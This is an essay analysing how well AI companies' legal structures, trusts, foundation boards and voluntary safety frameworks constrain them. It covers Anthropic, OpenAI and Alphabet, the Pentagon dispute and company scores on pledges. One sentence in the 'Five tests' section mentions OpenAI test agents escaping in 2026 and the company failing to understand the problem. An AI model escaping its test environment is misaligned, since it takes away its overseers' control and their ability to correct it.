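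Multiplying these ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Twelve independent policies would raise belief to 66%. But the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues studied published their policies after a shared round of promises at a 2024 summit in Seoul, so these are closer to one piece of evidence than to twelve.

The result also depends heavily on who supplies the probabilities. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper, 2026) describes a researcher and a critic who agree that nine of twelve observations favour a hypothesis. The combined ratio is 156,250 with the researcher's estimates of how much each observation counts, but about 15 with the critic's. A sceptic might say that the company held back its release because it lacked the chips to run the model or wanted the publicity,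 and so raise the probability of that decision under the structural view from 0.05 to 0.20. Belief in the reform view then rises only to 60%.

López and colleagues propose counting the observations on each side without grading their strength, then working out how biased the search would have to be to overturn the conclusion. In their example, the evidence is no longer strong if the researcher was just 1% more likely to find a favourable document than an unfavourable one. This is a concern for anyone who relies on what AI companies choose to announce.

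This arithmetic assumes that exactly one of the views is right. Collier warns in a 2019 addendum that rival explanations don't always exclude each other, and these two may not. Modest reform could work well against careless handling of customers' data but fail against a race to build AI that improves itself.

### Five tests

The two views differ most over cases where a company's incentives conflict with a rule. Each of these tests depends on finding such a case.

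| Test | What the reform view predicts | What the structural view predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Does a constraint hold when obeying it costs a company ground to rivals? | Often, if the reform is well designed | Only while the cost is small |
| Do companies weaken rules as the rules begin to bind? | Changes go in both directions and follow what companies learn | Companies loosen a rule shortly before it would stop them |
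| Do companies with different legal forms behave differently in the same situation? | Yes, in the direction of their charters | No, because they face the same pressures |
| Do outsiders find what a company had not disclosed? | Yes, and the company then changes course | They get too little access, or their findings change nothing |
| Do companies accept enforceable versions of rules they praise? | Yes, with penalties that would hurt | They praise the principle and resist the penalty |

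The most informative result would be a company keeping to a constraint while its rivals pulled ahead. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, want every developer to state publicly who can stop a training run or a release, and whether the stop would hold if competitors continued. If nobody has used or tested that power, they call it "a claim, not a fact". Lost revenue, as in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, doesn't by itself show that a constraint would hold if rivals pulled ahead.

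The test also has to look at what a company does, not only at whether it followed its policy, because some policies contain exceptions. Stelling and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's framework allows it to justify a release by how little risk the model adds compared with competitors' models. A company that used such a clause could follow its policy even after the policy had stopped constraining it. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that companies may misjudge a rival's safeguards and wrongly conclude that lowering their own is harmless.

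A company can have good reason to loosen a rule, since any first attempt at a safety policy will contain mistakes. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks and found that 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. If newly added commitments are counted as changes, the share falls to about 48%. The companies' own announcements didn't spell out 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings.

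Zhu uses that difference to choose between two explanations. If announcements are incomplete only because specialists lose track of the whole document, they should omit good and bad changes about equally often. They omit more of the bad ones, which fits better with organizations that display rules to outsiders and say less about relaxing them. Zhu doesn't infer intent. One weakness of the evidence is that Claude models, made by one of the companies in the study, did much of the classifying, and no human other than Zhu repeated it. To complete the test, someone would need to compare the date of each change with the company's test results and see whether the company loosened rules just as a model was about to break them.

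The effect of legal form is hard to test because founders choose it. People who set up a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance returns against a public purpose, probably cared more about safety to begin with, so their company might behave differently even if the charter had no effect. When Wang and colleagues scored companies on the White House commitments, OpenAI (83%) and Anthropic (80%), which both had unusual structures, ranked highest, but two ordinary companies, Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), were close behind. Better evidence would come from one company before and after a change of form, such as OpenAI's in 2025, or from several companies that receive the same demand at the same time.

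When outsiders discover a danger that a company hadn't disclosed, that counts against self-reporting and in favour of auditing. If the company then delays the product's release, a modest reform has worked, but if it releases the product anyway, that supports the structural view. When outsiders find nothing, they may have had poor access, and none of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read promised to let outside evaluators report without interference. A company may also fail to disclose a problem because it hasn't understood it, which points to poor monitoring more than to concealment. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that this happened with OpenAI's escaped test agents in 2026.

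A company's support for enforceable rules can be weaker evidence than it seems, because a racing company may welcome a rule that binds everybody and still not hold back alone. The penalty also has to be large enough to matter. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1m when a developer violates its own framework, whereas the earlier worked example needed a penalty of more than $28bn. A company risks very little by supporting a $1m fine, especially if it can rewrite the framework. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* raises this problem in the case of Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53 and later changed its own policy.

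### Few companies and no control group

With only five main frontier developers in the United States, coincidences are common. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with unusual legal structures, the highest framework scores of the five. If legal form had no effect and the order were random, they would still take the top two places one time in ten.

The companies also hold most of the information. Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had published, so a zero could mean that a company did nothing or that it didn't disclose what it did. Most of them scored zero for protecting the files that contain their models, but it may be sensible to keep some of those protections secret. The framework scores have a similar weakness, because a company that makes detailed promises but follows through poorly looks better than one that does good work without publicizing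 it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outsiders have done little to check whether companies follow their frameworks, partly because no standardized external audits exist.

Even a company that keeps every promise might have done the same things without promising. All sixteen signatories of the White House commitments publish what their models can do, but this is also advertising. Fourteen got full marks for helping people identify AI-made sound and images, although only eight made models that produce either. Knowing what a reform changed requires knowing what the companies would have done without it, which nobody can observe.

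Comparing behaviour before and after a law is a rough substitute. Zhu compared three framework revisions from before SB 53 took effect in January 2026 with five from afterwards. Companies failed to spell out 60% of the changes before and 67% after, but Zhu draws no causal conclusion from so few revisions. The frontier developers are all far above the law's size threshold, so researchers can't compare firms just above and just below it, as economists often do.

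A reform can work at today's stakes and fail at higher ones. In the worked example, raising the prize tenfold, from $100bn to $1tn, made the necessary penalty more than twenty times as large. Years of good behaviour at lower stakes would therefore be weak evidence of how companies would behave at higher ones. The most useful evidence is whether constraints fail more often as they cost companies more. If they do, that would support the structural view, even if most constraints had held so far.

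Waiting for better evidence is risky. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point to the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when calls for more evidence delayed regulation and protected industry. They argue that AI regulation should begin by making risks easier to identify and study. Audits and incident reports would help with this on either view, since they supply the facts needed for the five tests. A structuralist could still object that companies may release several generations of models while auditors are collecting those facts.

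## Do charters, trusts and foundation boards hold a company to its mission?

Anthropic and OpenAI have set up unusual legal structures to stop profit from deciding everything. If these structures work, a developer can restrain itself without waiting for a regulator, and the people deciding when to do so will know its models better than most outsiders could. Google is a useful comparison because its AI business belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary corporation.

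### What a public benefit corporation must do

Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic chose the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good as its public benefit. The law sets no weights for the three, so a board that cares a lot about safety and one that barely considers it can both claim to have balanced them.

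Under section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, only shareholders can challenge that balance in court, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2m worth if that is less. A hospital that suffers a cyberattack because a developer released a model too early could not bring such a case, though it might sue on other grounds.

Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 made this kind of lawsuit much cheaper to bring. Before then, shareholders needed a 2% stake to sue. That stake was worth roughly $28bn at the flotation price of $83 a share, based on the figure in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company. Shareholders now need only about 24,100 shares, worth about $2m at the same price, which a campaign group with a rich donor could buy.

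Winning in court would still be hard. Under the business judgment rule, courts don't second-guess decisions that directors made carefully and without a conflict of interest. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* adds that the same rule already protects directors of ordinary corporations who consider outsiders' interests, so some scholars consider the special form nearly redundant. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, largely agrees. A board that wants to delay a model can nearly always argue that a disaster would hurt shareholders in the long run, and judges rarely disagree.

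Being a public benefit corporation probably matters most when somebody tries to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Twitter in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Elon Musk offered far more than the directors' advisers thought Twitter was worth. Gadinis thinks the directors had a duty to sell, even if they thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have given that concern some weight.

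A company can also stop being a public benefit corporation. Musk's AI company, xAI, was one in Nevada for about a year and then became an ordinary corporation.

### Who holds power at Anthropic

Anthropic has used a version of this criticism to explain why it wanted more than a charter. The public benefit form lets directors weigh the public's interests but doesn't make them accountable to the public. Anthropic therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose most of its directors. Anthropic's lawyers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, that the trust's power comes from a special class of shares.

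The company now has five classes of share, and three of them carry votes but no money.

| Holder | Class | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trust | T (one share) | Appoints and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| The seven co-founders, through a jointly owned company | F (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote, including on the other three directors | No |
| The public and other ordinary shareholders | A | The remaining 49.9% | Yes |
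| Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | N | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| Employees other than the founders | E | Certain limited matters | No |

New share sales can't dilute the founders' 50.1%, and Lichtenberg calculates that each founder could give away 98% of their ordinary shares and still have a say over how that 50.1% is voted. If most founders can't agree on how to vote, the special share follows the public's votes. The special share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. The board would then split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Staggered terms slow hostile takeovers, but they also make it slower for ordinary shareholders to replace a board they dislike, which may be their purpose.

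Four of the trust's five seats were filled in late October 2026. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health organization. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems right, because all four have distinguished careers but none of them became known for work on AI safety.

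The trust's control of the board has also been weaker in practice than on paper. On 7 October 2026, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, counted three directors appointed by the trust and three by others. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties. The trust had not yet replaced Jay Kreps, who resigned in May. Its appointees seem to have held a majority for only a few weeks, from April, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, until Kreps left.

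Even a full set of four directors would give the trustees only indirect influence over a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus expressly denies them authority over strategy or day-to-day management. The trustees choose directors and give advice, the directors supervise managers, and the managers and their staff decide how to build and release the model. The board has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. But Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had seen no explicit rule requiring the board to decide whether a dangerous model is released.

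The trust has a right to advance notice of some actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This gives its directors a chance to object, if they have the votes.

### Who can overrule the trust?

Nobody outside Anthropic can give a complete answer, because the trust's governing agreement was still secret in early October. Under the company's charter, the trust's special share can become an ordinary one only if the trust and large majorities of several classes of shareholder consent. loops infers that any way to dissolve the trust without its consent must be in the governing agreement. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might restrict which directors the trust may choose.

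Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. It was describing a paper by the legal scholars Fried and Reiter on self-appointed guardians of company missions. They consider Anthropic's arrangement better than OpenAI's and call the investors' power a "kill switch". Governance Intelligence explains that this power lowers the risk that an unaccountable board will ruin investors, but also weakens the directors who are supposed to put safety first.

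After reading the October prospectus, Mowshowitz gave a different account, in which the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Perhaps the flotation moved that power from investors to insiders, or perhaps both accounts describe parts of a longer set of rules. Founders who believe in the mission might protect the trust from investors, but if they and their staff change their minds, the trust can't hold the company to its mission.

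Somebody also has to be able to sue the trustees if they neglect their job. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can do that, but this one has a purpose instead of beneficiaries, so Anthropic's lawyers gave the right to the company and to groups of shareholders who have held enough shares for long enough. *Amoral Drift* calls this odd. Shareholders might sue trustees who cost them money, but they have little reason to sue trustees who allow something unsafe and profitable.

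### OpenAI's foundation and Alphabet's motto

OpenAI started as a charity and later created a for-profit arm to raise money. Investors' returns from that arm were capped at up to 100 times what they put in, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. In October 2025, the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of it and can appoint and remove every director.

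OpenAI also signed a memorandum with California's attorney general. It gives the foundation's Safety and Security Committee the power to require changes to safety procedures and to stop a model's release, even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The published account of Anthropic's trust includes no express right to block a particular product.

In practice, according to Stokel-Walker, an internal advisory group assesses a model before release and recommends safeguards. Sam Altman, the chief executive, or somebody he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough. The committee is involved only if it chooses to intervene, so it must learn about a problem in time.

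Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar at UCLA, says of such directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has partly addressed this concern. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined that board in September 2026 and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. Kolter and Christiano know much more about AI than Anthropic's trustees do.

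Alphabet has neither a trust nor a foundation above it. Google's 2004 prospectus included the motto "Don't Be Evil", which wasn't legally binding. Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, describes its mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Public benefit corporation | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | Ordinary corporation |
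| Who picks the directors | The trust picks four of seven, and the founders' share normally decides the rest | The foundation picks all of them | Shareholders |
| Who above management can stop a release | The board, through its general authority | The company's board and, by express right, the foundation's safety committee | The board, through its general authority |
| Who can go to court over the mission | Shareholders with $2m of shares | Large enough shareholders, and state attorneys general through charity law | Nobody, since the mission isn't a legal duty |

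### The dismissal that lasted four days

OpenAI's nonprofit board used its main power, the power to dismiss the chief executive, when it removed Altman on 17 November 2023. The directors said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Many employees threatened to resign, and Microsoft, which had invested $10bn and supplied the company's computing power, promised them all jobs. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

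An independent review later found that OpenAI's board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about AI safety. One former director has defended the dismissal, saying that the aim was to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. Both accounts can be true, because a board that can't trust its chief executive can't supervise safety either. But nobody was trying to stop a particular model, so we can learn little from the episode about whether the board could have stopped one.

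Altman's dismissal does show that a formal power is of little use when the people a company depends on oppose its use. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but employees could leave for other jobs, and Microsoft controlled the servers. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off.

The staff also had money at stake. Outside investors had been preparing to buy employees' shares, and some pulled out after the dismissal and considered valuing the company's equity at zero. After Altman returned, the sale closed in February 2024 and valued the company at $80bn, nearly three times the previous year's $29bn. Loyalty to Altman and anger at a board that explained itself badly could have produced the same revolt. Since the staff generally held equity, we can't separate these motives from the financial one. A board that had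 publicly identified a specific danger might have kept more of its staff.

Anthropic's investors and customers asked that weekend whether the same thing could happen there. Time reported that Brian Israel, the company's lawyer, told them it couldn't. His answer was reassuring for anyone who feared losing a chief executive overnight, but less reassuring for anyone who hoped the trust could take drastic action in an emergency.

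### What the attorneys general obtained

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to remove the nonprofit's control altogether. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, the for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would give up control in return for shares, which would pay for separate charitable projects. OpenAI's leaders said they needed the change to attract more investment.

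*Not for Private Gain*, a public letter in April 2025, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan. AI researchers and experts in law and finance signed it, including three Nobel laureates. Under the arrangement OpenAI adopted in October, the foundation kept control of the board, and the safety committee got explicit power to stop releases. Aprill considers these protections stronger than those in the earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mostly handing out grants.

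Reformers can fairly count this as a success. OpenAI wanted to loosen a constraint, public officials objected, and the company accepted a tighter one than it had planned. But the officials had this power only because OpenAI began as a charity, and attorneys general can enforce a charity's purposes. No official has the same role at a company that was never a charity. Anthropic's founders started it as a business, which avoided OpenAI's legal complications but left the company without that outside enforcement.

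Removing the old cap on profits was a real loss in principle but perhaps a small one in practice, because an investor who put in $10bn under the highest cap could have taken $1tn before the limit applied. Future renegotiation is a bigger concern. One expert told Fortune in June that if OpenAI's structure got in the way of going public at a good price, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. If it does, their answer will be a good test of the agreement.

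Musk, who had helped to fund the nonprofit in its early days, sued Altman and OpenAI in 2024, alleging that they had betrayed its mission by commercializing the technology with Microsoft. The lawsuit hasn't undone the restructuring, and in November 2026 the foundation still held its 26% stake and its power over the directors. Musk was an awkward advocate for the charity because he owned a competing AI company that would have gained from any damage to OpenAI.

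### The Pentagon dispute

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test of Anthropic's structure would come when public benefit "becomes costly". The company has already faced one such test. In early 2026 it refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, and it lost the government's business.

Anthropic's legal fight over its designation as a supply-chain risk is unfinished. An August ruling found that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, but the company is still trying to reverse its September defeat on appeal.

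Google's decision to sign its own AI deal with the Pentagon provides a useful comparison. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, tried to stop the deal. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he recounts that senior managers insisted Google wouldn't cave, and that the company then quietly signed. Demis Hassabis, Google's AI chief, maintained that its principles "haven't changed". Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, had even signed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

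Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, refused, while Google, an ordinary corporation, signed. The reform view predicts this pattern. Financial pressure alone would not, because Google's advertising profits meant it could better withstand losing a contract. But Turner, who opposed the deal, gives only one side of the story, and the terms Google accepted may not have been the ones Anthropic refused.

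Anthropic's legal structure also probably didn't cause the refusal. The trust filled its fourth board seat only in April, about two months after the government retaliated, and the founders' 50.1% share didn't exist when the company refused. Directors of an ordinary corporation could have defended the same decision as good for the company's reputation, and Anthropic's founders might have refused under any charter.

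Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* suggests that a company's legal design influences how its board frames a decision. Since Anthropic has kept its mission at the center of its governance, it has less room to present any commercial expansion as part of the mission. On this account, a charter can influence a decision even if nobody ever sues. This seems plausible, but it is very hard to measure.

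### Why missions drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments. Their explanation doesn't need greedy shareholders. Suppose a million people each own one share, worth $100, in a company that avoids polluting a river. A bidder offers $110 a share and plans to pollute. Each shareholder would give up $30 to keep the river clean, so together they would lose far more than they gained from the sale. But if each thinks there is a one in 10,000 chance that their own decision settles the outcome, refusing costs them $10 and is worth only a third of a cent to them. So they all sell. Directors who want to keep their jobs see this coming and start polluting before a bidder appears. (The numbers are invented.)

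Anthropic's structure blocks this route, because a bidder who bought every public share would still have neither a majority of the general vote nor control of the board. Hart and Zingales suggest that founders protect a mission with unequal voting rights or boards like those of charitable foundations, and Anthropic has a version of both.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that these defenses limit the power of shareholders but not that of employees and major suppliers. AI companies pay staff in shares and buy computing power from technology giants that own large stakes in them. These "superstakeholders", as the chapter calls them, want profit as much as any shareholder does, and they can also cripple the company by leaving. OpenAI's board owed no duty to shareholders in 2023 and still gave in to pressure from its employees and its cloud supplier.

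Anthropic's finances support this argument more than its voting rules do. Google and Amazon hold shares with no ordinary votes. But Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30bn of its funding to revenue targets. If it does, a safety delay that cuts revenue could also cut the company's funding, whatever the trustees think. Broadcom, which supplies chips, has financed $42bn of Anthropic's chip costs with notes whose 9% annual interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. If the company borrowed the full amount and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65bn. Debts like these make a pause in sales riskier for the company, even if the lender has no seat on the board.

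Employees are harder to fit into the theory. At OpenAI in 2023, they took the side that also protected their shares. But at Google, some employees, including a very senior one, opposed the Pentagon deal or supported the competitor that had refused. Equity gives employees a reason to want profit, but they still have other motives. If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic's employees and founders together can overrule its trust, the trust's fate may depend on what sort of people the company hires.

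A listed share price could strengthen or weaken employees' support for the company's mission. Employees who can sell their shares on any weekday can afford to leave a company they consider reckless. But if the board ever stops a major release, they will also see within minutes how the share price responds.

One remedy the chapter considers is to give employees more shares if the company meets safety goals over three years and fewer if it has accidents. But the board would have to measure safety, which is difficult, and some dangers appear long after three years. Another is to issue debt that the company need not repay if it keeps to its mission, or cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Either kind of debt would make drifting from the mission expensive for all shareholders, but it would work only if enough investors accepted a lower return for the sake of the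 mission. According to the chapter, there are probably too few such investors.

The paper's strongest claim, that governance tools "will continue to fail", is too broad to rest on evidence from two companies. The paper appeared before the attorneys general obtained the October 2025 agreement and before Anthropic's refusal, both of which count against the claim. Its narrower point about who holds the leverage remains sound.

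### Would better guardians help?

Weiss sets two conditions for any such structure. It must improve the company's decisions, and it must not harm the company's ability to raise money and hire people so much that society loses more than it gains. Weiss thinks the best-known structures have trouble meeting either condition.

On the first point, Weiss shares the worry about informal power. Even guardians who care only about the public may give in if the company would otherwise collapse, and they may be right to if a worse company would take its place.

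Weiss also distinguishes conflicts of interest, where managers make unsafe decisions because they want money, from incompetence, where nobody recognizes the danger. Independent guardians help with conflicts of interest, but they usually know less than the founders about the product, so they may be worse at spotting a danger. OpenAI's arrangement looks better than Anthropic's here, since an AI specialist leads the committee that can stop a release. A trustee with Bernanke's background might be excellent at judging whether a board is asking the right questions, but that is a slower kind of protection.

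Weiss considers profit caps an unreliable way to reduce the appetite for profit. Some large technology companies invest mainly to get early access to the models or to sell computing power, and a cap on the returns from their shares doesn't limit those gains. A cap may also make investors less willing to give up present value for uncertain future benefits, including those of stricter safety standards.

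A cap on investors' returns can make them prefer an early release to more safety work. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a company can release a model now and be worth $100bn for certain, or spend another year on safety and have an even chance of being worth $300bn or nothing. Waiting is worth $150bn on average, so an investor who cares only about averages would wait. But if a cap limits what investors can take to $120bn, waiting is worth only $60bn to them on average, and they will want the release now.

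But by the same arithmetic, a cap on returns can encourage caution. If rushing offers a small chance of an enormous prize, a cap makes rushing less attractive. In the earlier worked example, companies ran the safety tests unprompted when the prize was small enough. A cap would therefore reduce the temptation to race if it were low enough to shrink the prize that investors and staff actually receive. OpenAI's cap, at up to 100 times the investment, was probably much too high to do this.

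Anthropic's flotation is evidence against Weiss's second worry, that unusual structures will deter investors. Investors paid about $93.5bn for shares that came with almost no control. They have become used to this, since 15 of the 31 technology companies that floated in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, according to figures Lichtenberg cites from the finance professor Jay Ritter. Weiss could reply that a famous company in the middle of a boom can secure terms that most startups can't. That is probably true, but the main concern here is the few companies at the frontier.

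But investors may have accepted the trust as a harmless extra, so the flotation doesn't show that they welcomed the mission. Giving founders a majority of the votes is standard practice at companies with no such mission, and Lichtenberg compares Anthropic's founders' share with Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta.

### Do the companies all end up in the same place?

The broadest case against these structures is *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a comparison of Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic that AI Now Institute published in November 2026. The three have similar missions but different legal forms, and OpenAI's form has changed over time. If form mattered, the companies' conduct should differ, but Lévesque concludes that all three resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest". Lévesque attributes this to the cost of training and running AI systems, which forces companies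 to keep raising money.

The comparison is well chosen because it includes a company with no special structure. But one clear exception is enough to disprove a claim about "any" tension, and the Pentagon dispute looks like one. Anthropic may also have hoped for some good publicity, but if fighting the government in court a few months before a flotation counts as financial interest, almost any decision could.

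In one passage of *Coming Soon* (2026), a summary of the findings, Lévesque says more cautiously that corporate structure alone does not force companies to act on their missions. The record supports this claim. OpenAI's structure didn't stop its leaders from trying to end the nonprofit's control, and it took two attorneys general to change the outcome. At Anthropic, the founders have so far wanted what the structure calls for, so nobody can tell whether the structure or the founders' wishes explain the company's conduct.

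The financial pressure that Lévesque describes is also greater on OpenAI than on Anthropic. If that pressure explains the companies' behavior, one would expect OpenAI to compromise its mission sooner, regardless of the two charters.

### Young structures and unseen influence

Defenders can say that critics are judging these structures too early. OpenAI's safety committee got its express power only in October 2025, and Anthropic's trust first filled all its board seats in 2026. The trust may matter most after the founders have gone. While they hold 50.1% of the general vote and agree with the mission, the trust has little to correct. When their special share lapses, the trust will have more power than anyone else over a company whose new managers may care less about its original purpose. According to the Reuters report, even if somebody with no interest in the mission got hold of the trust's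 share, the rules would still require directors to follow the provisions on public benefit.

Different people would be running the trust then. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, and turnover has been high. Two of the original five had left without being replaced by the time *Amoral Drift* appeared. Anthropic later announced the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as a trustee, but he wasn't among the four in office in October 2026. Research on foundation-owned companies suggests that they do best when the foundation's directors think of themselves as owners, and trustees who serve so briefly may never come to think that way.

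A second defense is that a veto can work without anyone using it, because managers who know that a committee would reject a reckless release may never propose one. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a committee that has never used its veto has any influence.

The defense gets weaker as the releases add up. Suppose that a committee with real power would visibly stop or delay one major release in ten (an invented figure), while a powerless one would never do so. Someone who starts by thinking the two are equally likely, and then sees no interventions, should lose confidence in the committee's power at the rate shown here.

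| Major releases with no visible intervention | Belief that the committee has real power |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 37% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 11% |

Frontier developers release several models a year, so a structure is soon tested. But the calculation assumes that outsiders would hear about an intervention. They might not hear if the committee quietly sent a model back for another month of testing, and the lack of reported interventions would then be much weaker evidence. Aprill points out that the law requires companies to disclose little about how they govern themselves.

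The companies could easily remove much of this doubt. OpenAI could publish how often its committee has asked for changes and whether any of them delayed a model. Anthropic could do the same for its board, and publish the trust and voting agreements in full, as loops has asked. These disclosures would let the public see whether the people with the power to say no have ever used it, without revealing anything useful to a competitor about how to train a model.

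## Do AI companies keep safety promises that no one can enforce?

Charters and trusts determine who may stop a model. Companies have mostly set out when to stop, and which dangers to test for, in voluntary pledges and policies that they can withdraw. California can fine developers for breaking their safety frameworks, but developers can still rewrite those frameworks.

### What became of the 2023 pledges

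Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House's voluntary commitments in July 2023. Eight more signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have people attack their models to find faults ("red-teaming"), to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), to label AI-made images and sound, and to report publicly on what their models could do.

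Wang and colleagues checked whether the companies had done these things by turning 30 word-for-word phrases from the commitments into yes-or-no questions. They then searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence that would justify a yes.

| Company | Score | Yes answers out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 25 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 24 |
| Google | 77% | 23 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 22 |
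| Meta and Amazon | At least 60% each | 18 or more |
| Average of all 16 | 53% | 16 |
| Apple | 13% | 4 |

The leaders' scores are close when counted in answers rather than percentages. Microsoft could have matched OpenAI by publishing three more documents. Apple is too far behind both companies for a few documents to explain the gap, though it had signed only five months before the evidence cutoff.

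The top six were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group. They may care more about safety, or have more staff to write about it. The pledges also suited them better, since some of the other signatories hardly train models.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Across three questions, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had 8 yeses between them, out of a possible 48 for all sixteen companies. Meta's zero is less significant than it seems because Meta was giving away the weights of its main models at the time. The incentives would lead one to expect roughly these results, since guarding weights is expensive and customers can't see it, but companies that guarded their weights in secret would score just as low.

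The July 2023 text also covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others the industry had already released. Read strictly, it did not apply to a company whose models always trailed the leader's. The September version applied instead to models more powerful than the signatory's own best.

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a pledge, saying what they did and whether they changed anything because of the pledge. The 2023 signatories were not required to do this.

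### How much the safety frameworks promise

A safety framework is supposed to work as a set of if-then rules. The company picks a measurable sign of danger and a measurable standard of protection, and commits to meeting the standard before its models show that sign. In an invented example, if a model helps untrained people complete half the steps of a laboratory test related to bioweapons, the company's filters must block 99.9% of attempts to get that help. If the filters can't do this, the company pauses. An outsider with access to both test results could tell whether the company kept its promise.

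In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published an evaluation of twelve companies' safety frameworks. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%, and copying the best existing provisions would have raised it to 54%.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Many frameworks use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how anyone would measure them. Most also use phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development, so a company can keep its promise without taking those steps.

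It is also usually unclear who would decide. Only Anthropic describes in detail a role resembling that of an executive in charge of managing risk, which banks routinely have. Microsoft, Cohere and G42, an Emirati company, mention a related role, and the median score on this criterion is zero.

Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young field, since older industries had decades of accidents to learn from. Because they scored documents, a score of 18% means that a company has made few promises precise enough to break, not that it breaks four promises out of five. This makes the companies' honesty hard to judge, because outsiders can catch a company breaking a precise promise much more easily than a vague one.

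### What a grade can show

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more than the frameworks. For the latest edition (Summer 2026), seven experts graded nine companies in six areas. Krishan (2026) reports in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that Anthropic came first overall and led in five of the six. Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reported that the industry as a whole did badly on preparing for threats to humanity's existence.

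Anthropic did well in all three exercises, so its high rank probably isn't a quirk of one method. But all three reward companies for publishing things, so they are less independent of one another than they look. The institute also isn't neutral. It organized the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models, so its criticism of the industry is unsurprising.

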